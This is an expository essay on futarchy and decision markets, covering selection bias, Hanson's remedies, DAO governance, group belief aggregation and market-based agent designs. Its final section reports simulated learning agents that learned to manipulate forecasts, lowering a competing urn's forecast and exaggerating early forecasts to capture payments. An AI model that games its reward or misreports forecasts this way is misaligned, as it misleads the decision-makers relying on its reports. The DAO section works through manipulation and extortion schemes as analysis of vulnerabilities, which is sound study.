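Could a cleverer payment make traders bid what they believe about B, however early they trade? Dynomight claimed to prove that none can. Let x be the amount a trader pays, Y the market's final price, and Z the outcome that the action would produce if somebody took it. The market pays her f(x, Y, Z), where f can be any function, except that she gets exactly x back whenever Y is below a threshold c. Her own trade has no effect on Y. Now compare two beliefs she might hold that meet these conditions:

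- Both give the same chance, above zero, that Y ends below c.
- Both give the same joint probabilities for Y and Z when Y is at least c.
- They give different expected values of Z when Y is below c.

Under either belief, she gets x back if the market cancels her trade and faces the same gamble if it doesn't, so her expected payment doesn't depend on f. She should therefore bid the same amount under both. But the overall expected value of Z differs between the two beliefs, so her bid can't equal it both times.

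For example, suppose two traders agree that the market has a 50% chance of going ahead, and that the coin has a 70% chance of landing heads if it does. One trader thinks the chance of heads is 10% if the market cancels, and the other thinks it is 50%. Their overall estimates for heads are therefore 40% and 60%, but no payment formula can distinguish the two traders.

The proof is correct, and it extends to two competing coins if we treat the other coin's price as an unpredictable threshold. It is closely related to Chen and colleagues' result that no payment can reward honesty about an action that nobody will take. But the word "impossibility" overstates what it shows. The proof concerns a trader who doesn't yet know whether the price will end up below c, so it doesn't apply to a last trader whose bet is certain to stand. It also doesn't rule out good choices, only accurate prices. And it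 assumes that the organiser never takes the action at a price below c, a rule the organiser can drop.

### Hanson's remedies

Hanson concedes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that prices in Dynomight's examples are badly biased and that it would be a mistake to act on them naively. He blames the order of events, in which new information arrives after the price but before the decision. He advises avoiding that order, as he has since a talk in 1999, and his *Decision Selection Bias* lists several ways to do so.

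People with access to the decision-maker's information should be allowed to trade, or should publish what they know. In the new-product example, directors who knew the product had failed would push the prices to 100 and 95, which point to the right decision. This works only if the directors trade and control the decision. A hostile buyer might take over the company and dismiss both the board and the chief executive. For that case, Hanson proposes making the bets conditional on the board approving her dismissal, which it does control. A critic replied that the board might be dismissed before it could decide.

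The organiser should also announce exactly when the decision will be made and use prices from a short period just before it. Hanson would pay extra for information shortly before that period, to draw out news that might otherwise arrive during it.

Dynomight also gave an example of this, in which the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30 every day. A 1 closes the market immediately, a 2 reveals coin B's type, and any other number changes nothing. Closing and revealing are equally likely to come first, so if B is the default choice, a bet on it stands with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.795. A contract on B is then worth 0.59/0.795 = 0.74, and it is still worth that just before the market closes, because nobody knows the market will close that day.

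Hanson's solution is to hold a separate decision market before each possible decision, with three options: flip A, flip B, or wait. A bet on flipping B now would be worth 0.59, because no news can arrive between the bet and the flip. If the organiser can wait until B's type is known, waiting gives heads with probability 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60 = 0.836, and the market should recommend it. This seems a good solution for coins, but a government that could pass a law on any day of the year would need a great many markets, nearly all of which would end in refunds.

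Finally, the organiser can sometimes decide at random. Hanson once suggested rolling two dice and, on a double one, tossing a coin to decide whether to change the policy. Prices conditional on a double one would then show the policy's effects, because the toss is independent of everything else that affects the outcome. But a bet on either policy would stand only once in 72 times. If a contract that should cost 0.65 sells for 0.60, a buyer expects to gain 0.05/72, or about 0.0007, which is hardly worth tying up 0.60 for.

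More recently, he proposed randomly rejecting 5% of the changes that the market would otherwise accept. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change. A reader asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the random rejection itself, and the arithmetic supports this concern. If the market favours 60 of 100 proposals, it rejects the other 40 as usual and three of the 60 at random. Only 7% of all rejections are random, so a price conditional on rejection still mostly reflects the ordinary ones.

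### Is futarchy parasitic on what it governs?

A critic went further in January 2026, arguing that traders would distort the estimates even without outside news or secretive officials. The critic's example is a giant bronze bull in Times Square that costs half a billion dollars and does slightly more harm than good. People might believe that a country builds such things only when it is doing well.

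Suppose welfare will be 110 in good times and 90 in bad times, both are equally likely, and the bull lowers welfare by 1. If the chance of adoption is 60% in good times and 40% in bad times, expected welfare given adoption is 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 90 − 1 = 101. Given rejection, it is 98. The bull is therefore approved, even though it lowers welfare. By the same reasoning, a useful rescue package might be rejected because adopting one would signal a crisis. The critic calls futarchy parasitic because traders profit from betting on the state of the economy while the public pays for the bull.

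The arithmetic is right, but the critic's formal model simply assumes that adoption is more likely in good times. If the decision depends only on closing prices, and traders have pooled what they know by the time the market closes, good times are equally likely under both options. The price is then 99 with the bull and 100 without it, so the market rejects the bull.

A harmful belief could still survive in another way. Suppose everyone thinks that the market would reject the bull only on terrible news, so welfare given rejection trades at 90, while welfare given adoption trades at 99. The government builds the bull, bets on rejection are always called off, and nobody finds out that the belief was wrong. A rich trader could profit by pushing the price of welfare given rejection just above 99, because the government would then reject the bull and welfare would average 100. However, the other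 traders might take her purchases for a mistake and push the price back down. Such superstitions are possible, but there is no evidence yet that they would be the normal result.

The critic also doubts that randomising helps. If the government decides 5% of cases by coin toss but lets all bets stand, the bull's apparent advantage falls only from 3 to 2.8. If bets stand only in the random cases, the prices are right, but distorting them costs little. Suppose officials decide 1% of cases by coin toss, and otherwise give a contract to the firm with the higher price 80% of the time. A bad firm that props up its own price wins the contract 79% of the time and risks its stake only 0.5% of the time. It could stake about 158 times the contract's value before it expected to lose money. An honest trader who bets against it must tie up as much money for a 0.5% chance of a profit.

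A reader suggested a partial remedy. Somebody could sell, for about half a cent each, claims that pay $1 only if the random draw makes a particular bet stand. Traders could post these claims as security instead of cash, so correcting a price would no longer tie up much money.

The scaled payments described in the previous section reward estimates of effects and also let people act on them, so the critic's conclusion that no payment can do both is too strong. With these payments, a trader who buys coin B at a price of x has an expected profit of 0.59 − x, however the afternoon's news affects the organiser's choice, so even at noon she should pay no more than 0.59. Dynomight's theorem doesn't apply, because B always has some chance of being flipped.

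### Where the two sides still disagree

Hanson and his critics mostly agree on the formulas. He accepts that a conditional price estimates the outcome given the decision, and that this differs from the decision's effect when the decision maker uses information the prices don't reflect. They accept that random decisions can remove the difference. One open mathematical question is when closing prices will indicate the best action if traders still hold different information at the close. Neither side has proved that they will or won't under realistic assumptions.

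The larger disagreement is about how often the problem occurs. Hanson calls it "rare overall", citing a series of diagrams in which share values with and without the chief executive are spread evenly over ovals of different shapes. Only a few of the shapes lead to the wrong advice. His argument is reasonable for the ovals, but it can't show how often real decisions resemble the ones that lead to the wrong advice.

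In the bull example, welfare differs by 20 points between good and bad times, but the bull changes it by only one point, so even a weak link between adoption and the economy outweighs the bull's effect. National policies also often have small effects compared with other influences on welfare. The bias should be much smaller when the choice largely determines the outcome, as when a company decides which of two very different products to launch. It is therefore likely to be worst for futarchy as a form of government and milder for small, frequent decisions, which also suit randomising.

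There is little field evidence. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran internal markets on how much customers would like various car features if the company tested them. Prices for the less promising features tended to be too high. The critic suspects that traders saw a decision to test a feature as a sign that the feature had some merit. Partway through, Ford changed how it settled these markets, so other explanations are hard to exclude.

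### Two trials on Manifold

In 2025, Manifold user Bolton Bailey ran a real market on Dynomight's coins, with the same odds as above. Everyone knew that B's type would be revealed 24 hours before the close, and that the coin with the higher closing price would be flipped. Dynomight predicted that B would trade above A.

It did, with B's price soon rising to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter. Another user added derivative markets on both coins to try to correct the price, but the gap remained.

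The trial is good evidence that ordinary traders understand what a refund is worth. But it isn't evidence that a decision market will choose the wrong action, because everybody knew by the close whether B was a good coin, so this market couldn't choose wrongly. Dynomight agreed that the closing prices reflected causes. The daily-draw version would have been a harder test, since that market can close with B wrongly priced highest.

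The argument for the bias assumes only some chance of relevant news before the decision. The newsletter article treats the coins as an avoidable special case, and correctly points out that real decisions seldom come with exactly known odds and a scheduled announcement that settles everything. But the argument doesn't require either of those conditions.

In another trial, Manifold's traders played rock paper scissors against a user called Tumbles, who committed to each move before the betting on it opened. Each of the three options had a contract that would pay if the traders won the best-of-seven match, and the traders played the option with the highest price. Tumbles could also bet, except in the last 12 hours of a round, and so could try to mislead the others. The traders won 4–3. Random moves would win such a match half the time, so the result is almost no evidence about whether the prices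 contained any information.

### Futarchy in blockchain organisations

Buterin (2014), in *An Introduction to Futarchy*, saw decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) as a natural place to test futarchy. DAOs use programs on a blockchain to carry out their members' decisions, and they can try a new form of governance much faster than a state can.

*Futarchy in decentralized science* (Weidener and Shilina, 2025) describes a contest in which Optimism, a blockchain network, used conditional markets to rank 23 grant applicants. Optimism funded the five forecast to add the most to the total value of deposits on its group of networks. A project could have a high forecast conditional on a grant because the grant would help or because the project was about to grow anyway. Distinguishing these explanations would require a second forecast for each project, conditional on no grant, and the selection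 problem could still affect both forecasts.

Weidener and Shilina also asked, without running any markets, whether futarchy would have changed past decisions at VitaDAO, which funds research on ageing. They estimated the results of each proposal themselves, already knowing how the vote had gone, and compared what happened after approval with a cautious guess at what would have happened otherwise. They found that futarchy would have agreed with every decision they modelled, but this method made agreement close to guaranteed. They present the exercise as a rough approximation, not a validation.

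Many DAOs have a tradable token whose price can serve as a measure of success. A proposal passes if the token's price conditional on passing is high enough compared with its price conditional on failing. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, describes several ways to abuse this rule, assuming that the price conditional on passing must be at least 2% higher.

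A proposer can exploit decision selection bias on purpose. Suppose a proposer asks for $600,000 for a marketing campaign that has a 20% chance of including a promotion by a major exchange. The campaign is worth $1.2 million to token holders with the promotion and $100,000 without it, so token holders should expect to lose $280,000 by funding it. But if traders will learn during trading whether the promotion is included, the proposal is more likely to pass when it is, and token holders then gain $600,000. Traders therefore price the token conditional on the proposal passing higher than the 20% chance would justify. DAOs often average prices over a period so that a brief manipulation won't work, but this also gives weight to early prices, which the bias affects most.

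A proposer can also get a proposal passed by bidding up its conditional price. Suppose a consultant asks for $1 million for useless work, and the token would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed and $1.00 if it failed. If he holds the price conditional on passing at $1.02 and the proposal passes, he loses $0.04 on each token he buys. He still profits unless other people sell him at least 25 million tokens. If the proposal fails, the market refunds his trades.

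A decision market can lead a DAO to give in to a threat even when its prices correctly show the effect of each option. In one case, a firm that supplies trading services asks for $500,000 to renew a contract worth $100,000, and threatens to withdraw abruptly if the DAO refuses. The token's value falls to 0.99 if the proposal passes and, because of the threat, to 0.965 if it fails. Paying is better than refusing, so accurate prices will be higher for paying. The DAO would do better with a policy of never giving in to threats, but a rule that compares options one proposal at a time can't commit it to that policy.

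The post suggests having reviewers reject vague, threatening or abusive proposals before trading starts, but this returns power to the people futarchy was supposed to replace. Its cases are all worked examples, not records of attacks, and one reader thought that actual traders would resist such attacks. When somebody asked Kleros, another blockchain organisation, to hire him at an inflated salary, the reader estimated the direct cost at 1% or 2% of the token's value. But he would have valued the token 5–10% lower if the proposal passed, because that would have shown that the organisation gave money away for political reasons. This is selection bias again, since passing the proposal might reveal a weakness without causing it, but here the bias would help the organisation to refuse.

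## Markets that choose actions for a group or a single agent

Futarchy collects a group's values by voting and its beliefs by betting, then uses both to choose a policy. Economists had studied this separation of values and beliefs before Hanson proposed futarchy. They asked whether a group whose members differ in beliefs and tastes can act like a single rational agent, who assigns a probability to every state of the world and a utility to every outcome, and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

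Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on their values.
- If all the members hold the same beliefs, so does the group.
- The group never chooses an action when every member prefers another.
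- No single member dictates the group's beliefs.

Futarchy separates beliefs from values, and its prices normally reflect the beliefs of more than one trader. So it must sometimes choose a policy even though every member prefers the same alternative.

### A duel that both sides want

An example makes this seemingly serious defect look more like good sense. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who may fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, −5 to dying and 0 to not fighting. Each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, so his expected utility from fighting is 0.85 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, and both prefer the duel.

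A group that averages their beliefs gives each man a 50% chance of winning. Whoever wins, the average utility is (1 − 5)/2 = −2, so the group forbids a duel that both of its members want. The two men agree only because their beliefs contradict each other. Mongin (2017, written in 1997) calls this spurious unanimity. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) gives another example, in which everyone votes to leave a union of states. Some voters want their country to be open to the world and the others want it to be isolated, and each group thinks that leaving will bring about what it wants.

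A more sophisticated average doesn't help. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group that respects unanimous preferences must value each action at a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities. Suppose the two gentlemen have equal weights. If the first man is stronger, the sum is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10 for his victory and 0.85 × (−5) + 0.15 × 1 = −4.10 for his opponent's. If the second man is stronger, the two values are swapped. The sum is therefore higher when the stronger man wins, but a utility function must give the first man's victory the same value in both states. No single set of probabilities and utilities can therefore reproduce the weighted sum unless one man's weight is zero.

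Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* proves two results about a group of two people whose probabilities differ and whose utility functions are not rescaled or reversed versions of each other. If the group prefers whatever both people strictly prefer, it must copy one person's beliefs and tastes. If it must also prefer an option when one person strictly prefers it and the other is indifferent, copying no longer works, because the person it copies may be the indifferent one.

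For larger groups, the theorem needs stronger assumptions about how much people differ, such as that nobody's probabilities are a weighted combination of other people's. Under that assumption, the group must copy somebody's tastes. Mongin (1995) notes in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* that other solutions may exist without such assumptions.

One could also let the utility of an outcome depend on the state of the world. The weighted sum above would then count as rational, and the impossibility would disappear. Mongin considers this a poor solution because it makes the group's probabilities impossible to distinguish from its utilities. When he adds enough structure to recover the probabilities, much of the impossibility returns.

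### Which agreements should count

Gilboa and colleagues still require the group to be rational, but they require it to respect a unanimous judgement between options only when everybody agrees on the probabilities of the options' outcomes. They proved that a group meets this condition exactly when its utility function is a linear combination of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a linear combination of theirs. The price in a Kelly market is a wealth-weighted average of the traders' beliefs, so a futarchy that took its probabilities from this price and used a weighted sum of the members' utilities would meet the condition.

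*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) instead proposes accepting a unanimous preference only if a single belief, held by everyone, could justify it for each person. The duel fails this test because the first gentleman needs his chance of winning to be above 5/6, while the second needs that same chance to be below 1/6. A bet between two risk-neutral traders at a price of 0.6 also fails, since one needs a probability above 0.6 and the other needs one below it. On this view, a prediction market has to be justified by what other people do with the price, rather than by the gains its traders expect.

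Even agreement about probabilities can mislead. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses "complementary ignorance", in which people agree only because each lacks the others' evidence. For example, the two directors who each reached 0.7 on independent evidence might consider a project that gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 3 if it fails. Each expects to lose 0.2, so both reject it, and the condition on equal probabilities requires the group to reject it too. If they pooled their evidence, the probability of success would be 0.84 and the expected gain would be 0.38.

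*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes a 2016 rule by Danan and others that instead respects unanimous preferences where tastes agree. The rule allows each person to hold a range of probabilities. The group's tastes are then a weighted sum of its members' tastes, and every probability the group considers must be a weighted average of probabilities its members hold.

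Dietrich also requires the group to respond to news by Bayes' rule, which these proposals do not. In his version of the duel, the second gentleman doesn't mind dying (he gives it a utility of 0) and may have a superior weapon. The first gentleman assigns probability 0.85 to "first is stronger", 0.05 to "second is stronger" and 0.10 to "second has the better weapon". The second assigns them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. Then everyone learns that the weapons are equal.

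| How the group combines beliefs | Value of duel before the news | Value after the news | Value Bayes' rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic average | −0.75 | −0.19 | 0.08 |
| Geometric average, rescaled | −0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With the arithmetic average, the group still forbids the duel after the news, although its earlier beliefs imply that it should now allow the duel. Dietrich proved that with three or more states, only one kind of rule avoids such reversals, varies continuously, and respects unanimity at least when everyone shares the same beliefs about everything. This kind of rule adds up utilities and takes a geometric average of probabilities. Traders with exponential utility also produce a geometric average, so the choice between the two kinds of price matters to a group that has to carry out a plan over time.

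### Giving more weight to the better forecaster

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Andrew Critch kept every unanimous preference, spurious or not. He asked how a machine serving two people must act so that no other policy would be better for both in their own judgment. He later worked on this question with Nishant Desai and Stuart Russell.

Such a policy maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, where E₁ is an expectation under the first person's beliefs. We can split this sum according to what the machine will observe, o:

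Σ [w₁P₁(o) × E₁(U₁ given o) + w₂P₂(o) × E₂(U₂ given o)].

Once the machine has seen o, only the terms for that observation matter, so it should act as though the weights were w₁P₁(o) and w₂P₂(o). If the starting weights are equal and one person gave rain a probability of 0.8 while the other gave it 0.4, the weights after rain are 2 to 1. After a dry night they are 0.2 to 0.6, or 1 to 3.

Suppose the two people own the machine jointly, and each wants it for as many of tomorrow's ten hours as possible and values every hour equally. The best policy gives all ten hours to the first owner if it rains and to the second if it doesn't. By their own forecasts, the first expects eight hours and the second expects six, while an equal split would give them five each. If each extra hour is instead worth less than the one before, with utility equal to the logarithm of hours, the best policy divides the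 hours in proportion to the weights, just as settled bets divide money among Kelly bettors.

The owners have in effect made a bet, and *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) suggests that stating it openly might make such contracts easier to negotiate. It also points out that the owners have to remain willing to honour the contract once its bets have settled. This is demanding, because if each owner's forecast stays the same for ten nights and it rains every night, the weights become 1,024 to 1 and the second owner gets almost nothing. The weights depend only on how well each person predicted what the machine would see, including things unrelated to their dispute, and not on whose wishes matter more. Anyone who thinks the group shouldn't endorse the duel has the same reason to distrust this policy, since both rely on each side's confidence that the other is wrong.

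### A market without a utility function

Wentworth argued that a market of traders who each maximise their own utility can resist exploitation without maximising any utility function of its own. *Why Not Subagents?* restates the argument and revises its conclusion.

*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* uses a market for peppers and mushrooms to show that a group can lack a utility function and still avoid exploitation. Alice's utility is log₁₀ p + log₁₀₀ m for p peppers and m mushrooms, so she spends two thirds of her wealth on peppers. Bob has the opposite tastes, and together they own 90 of each vegetable. A mushroom costs 0.67 peppers if Alice has 80% of the wealth, and 1.5 peppers if Bob does. A utility function of the total stock would give the same exchange rate in both cases, so the market has no such function. Still, no outsider can drain the market, because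 Alice and Bob accept only trades that leave neither of them worse off.

The dialogue points out that a system that nobody can pump for resources has a utility function only if it also never passes up a sure gain. This market can pass one up. Suppose that while Alice is rich, an outsider offers a mushroom for 0.9 peppers, and nobody buys. A court then orders Alice to pay most of her wealth to Bob. The outsider now offers 1.1 peppers for a mushroom, and nobody sells. If Alice and Bob had accepted both offers, they would have had 0.2 more peppers between them.

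*Why Not Subagents?* argues that members of such a system will tend to sign contracts that remove these losses and make the system's preferences complete. Suppose Alice and Bob jointly hold A and may veto any trade. Their utilities are as follows.

| Option | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| A with a bonus | 3 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 |

Alice and Bob jointly hold A. Someone will offer to swap A for B, and then to swap B for A plus a bonus. Alice vetoes the first trade, so they keep A without the bonus, although both would prefer to have it. They could get the bonus by signing a contract to make both trades. They need to sign it before the first trade, because Bob would veto the second once they held B.

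In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Elliott Thornley objected that it considers only one decision rule, a short-sighted veto on each trade. Alice and Bob could instead compare whole plans and rule out any plan that is worse for both of them than some other plan. They would then never end up with plain A, and they still wouldn't need to rank B against A with the bonus.

Thornley seems right that avoiding sure losses doesn't require a utility function. But whether a group acts as if it had one depends partly on its contracts. If Alice and Bob share the same beliefs and can randomise between plans, any plan they can't improve for both of them maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. One contract covering all their future decisions would fix those weights permanently, so they would act like a single agent. If they negotiate each decision separately, the weights can differ every time.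 If their beliefs differ, even a permanent contract would shift the weights, as Critch's policy does.

### Why conditional prices fail an agent that never tries an action

A single agent could also run a market internally and act on its prices. The obvious design uses a logical inductor. For each action, the agent looks up the inductor's expected reward conditional on "I take this action", then takes the action with the highest value.

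Suppose the agent faces the same two options every day. Option A pays 0.5. Option B would always pay 1, but the agent can learn this only by trying it. A contract on "I take B" is priced at 0.0001 and one on "I take B and get paid" at 0.00001, so the expected reward conditional on B is 0.1, and the agent takes A. A trader who suspects that B pays 1 could buy one contract on the second sentence and sell a tenth of a contract on the first, at no net cost. She would gain 0.9 if the agent took B. But the agent takes A, so both sentences are false and she gains nothing. She can repeat this trade forever without exploiting the market, so the false estimate can persist without violating the criterion.

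In a decision market, a wrong forecast about an untested product goes uncorrected for the same reason. The problem is worse for the agent in one respect, because the market also forecasts the agent's own choice. The lower the probability the market gives to the agent choosing B, the less money any trader can make by correcting the prices.

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) credit Garrabrant with pointing out this failure in 2017 and note that randomising can fix it. If the agent takes each action with some small probability, using random numbers that no trader can predict, contracts conditional on B will take effect repeatedly, and traders who know B's value can profit.

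However, an agent that follows market prices with forced exploration can earn less than it otherwise could when the rewards depend on how likely it is to choose an action. Their example is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which the payoffs depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. If the agent takes the first option with probability p, that option pays 0.25 + 0.5p, and the second pays 0.25p more. The second option pays more in any given round, so accurate conditional prices always favour it. An agent that follows them and explores 5% of the time has p = 0.05 and earns about 0.29 on average. If it took the first option 95% of the time, it would earn about 0.74.

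Minimising regret gives the same result. The agent's expected regret is p²/4, which is lowest when p = 0, where its reward is also lowest. Philosophers disagree about which option is rational in Newcomb's problem, and defenders of the second option will say that the agent is choosing well in a situation where good choices earn less. Oesterheld and colleagues also object to making randomisation part of the definition of rationality, since an agent might not have a source of unpredictable numbers.

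### Programs that bid for control

In their own theory, they no longer try to estimate the reward that every untaken action would have given. In each round, the agent chooses an option from a list, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It learns nothing about the other options. A hypothesis is a program that outputs a recommended option and a promised reward for taking it.

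The agent chooses by holding an auction among these programs:

1. Each program bids the reward it promises or its current wealth, whichever is lower.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and adopts the bid as its own estimate of the reward.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Its wealth grows if the reward exceeds the bid.
4. Every program on the active list receives a small allowance. For example, program i might join the list after round i and then receive 1/(n × i²) in each round n.

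Suppose every round offers a choice between a guaranteed 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if some remote binary digit of π is 1. The first program recommends the guaranteed reward and promises 0.6, so it breaks even whenever it wins. The second recommends the bet and promises 0.9. If nobody can predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average. The second program must bid more than 0.6 to win, so it loses at least 0.1 per win on average. Its allowances over the first million rounds add up to about 3.2, enough to cover the losses from at most about 32 wins. But the allowances have an infinite sum, so the program can always eventually bid enough to win again.

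The rationality criterion itself doesn't mention an auction. Let e_t be the agent's estimate in round t and r_t the reward. The agent must satisfy two conditions:

- It doesn't overestimate its rewards in the long run. That is, the limit of the average of e_t − r_t is at most 0.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. It must have tested the hypothesis by taking the recommended option in some rounds, and the sum of reward minus promise over those tests must fall towards minus infinity, as measured in the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis.

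Either condition alone is easy to satisfy. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and one that always estimates 1 never has to test a hypothesis. Together, the two conditions require the agent to earn at least what reliable hypotheses promise. If a hypothesis always promises 0.6 and delivers it, no test can refute it, so the agent's estimate can fall below 0.6 only finitely often. Since the estimates can't exceed the rewards on average, the agent must earn at least 0.6 per round in the long run.

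The auction meets the first condition because no program's wealth falls below zero once it has any. The agent's total overestimate therefore can't exceed the total allowance, which is about 21 over the first million rounds with the formula above. The auction meets the second condition because a rejected program keeps receiving money until it can afford its full promise, so a program stays poor only if it keeps losing money.

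Oesterheld and colleagues derive several guarantees from the criterion. If some option always pays at least a given amount, and an efficient program can identify both the option and the amount, the agent earns at least that much on average in the limit. It also earns at least the mean payoff of any option whose payoffs are random, or that no efficient method can distinguish from random. It therefore learns to take the bet on π when the certain alternative pays less than 0.5.

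The criterion also handles problems that an agent who knows everything cannot solve. Suppose one option pays 0.5 and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew both payoffs would always prefer the option it was not going to take. Under the criterion, the second option's payoff doesn't matter when the agent takes the first. The second option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent learns to take the certain 0.5 almost always.

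The auction takes slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers, which are programs. Any method needs some extra time, because if the agent used no more time than its hypotheses, one of them could simulate it, recommend an option the agent was not going to take, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, which violates the second condition.

Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that their play can converge arbitrarily close to any pattern that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed choice. Each agent considers only the current round, so their cooperation doesn't depend on the usual threat of future retaliation.

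The proof shows how loose the criterion is. In some randomly chosen rounds, one player tries an option while the other makes that option as unrewarding as possible, and only these rounds count as tests. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and predicts a high reward fails these tests repeatedly. The criterion then allows the agent to reject it, even though defecting in the ordinary rounds would have earned a high reward. Under the theorem, agents can cooperate, but they can also settle on many other patterns, some much worse for both.

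Like logical induction, the theory guarantees nothing about any particular decision, because its results concern long-run averages. It also assumes that a bad choice loses at most one round's reward. The method shouldn't be used to choose medicines for a patient, because the agent has to test every promise of high reward infinitely often.

### Training agents through a decision market

The auction selects one program to follow, while a decision market can combine what several learners know. Wang and Pfeiffer showed this in simulations of repeated choices with scaled payments. A decision-maker picks one of two urns and wants the "red" type, in which two thirds of the balls are red, rather than the other type, in which one third are. Each agent privately sees one ball from a random urn, and the agents take turns revising the forecasts for both urns. The decision-maker then picks the urn with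 the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other urn 10% of the time.

The agents began with random rules for making forecasts from the balls they saw and earlier forecasts, and adjusted these rules in whatever direction raised their scores. By Bayes' rule, a red ball should double the odds that its urn is red, and the agents learned approximately this response. With 3, 5, 9 or 15 agents, the final forecasts became nearly as accurate as those of an observer who saw every ball. A single learner that received all the balls did equally well, but its training time grew with the number of balls, while the group's training time didn't depend on the number of agents.

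These results show that the incentives work for simple learners that keep their evidence private. The task suits these learners unusually well because the correct rule adds a fixed number to the log-odds for each ball, and every agent's rule already had that form. The task would be harder if pieces of evidence overlapped or interacted.

Wang and Pfeiffer also tested a version in which the decision-maker always picks the urn with the higher forecast and payments are not scaled. A lone agent usually still learned to report honestly, though it could have earned more by manipulation. Some agents learned to lower the competing urn's forecast, as the trader in the earlier example did with wind power. For example, if the forecasts start at 0.5 for urn 1 and 0.7 for urn 2, an agent that sees a red ball from urn 1 can honestly raise urn 1's forecast to 0.67, lower urn 2's below that so that urn 1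 is picked, and expect to earn 0.057.

The agents never learned the corresponding trick for a blue ball. It pays only after a large jump that pushes urn 2 below 0.33, and lowering it only part of the way loses money. Learning by small steps therefore doesn't find it.

With three agents, the first learned to exaggerate the forecasts for both urns. This is profitable because of the decision selection bias described in the previous section. The decision-maker will pick whichever urn looks better after the later reports, and that urn is more likely than average to be red. Suppose both urns start at 0.5 and the only later evidence is one ball from urn 1. The decision-maker picks urn 1 if the ball is red and urn 2 if it is blue, so the chosen urn is red with probability 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.58. An agent with no private information can raise both forecasts to 0.58 and expect to earn 0.014,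 provided the later agents correct them.

In the simulations, the later agents corrected the exaggeration, and the final forecasts were about as accurate as under the random rule. The first agent received by far the largest share of the payments. A decision-maker who cares only about picking the right urn might accept that, but the payments would no longer show which agents had supplied useful information.
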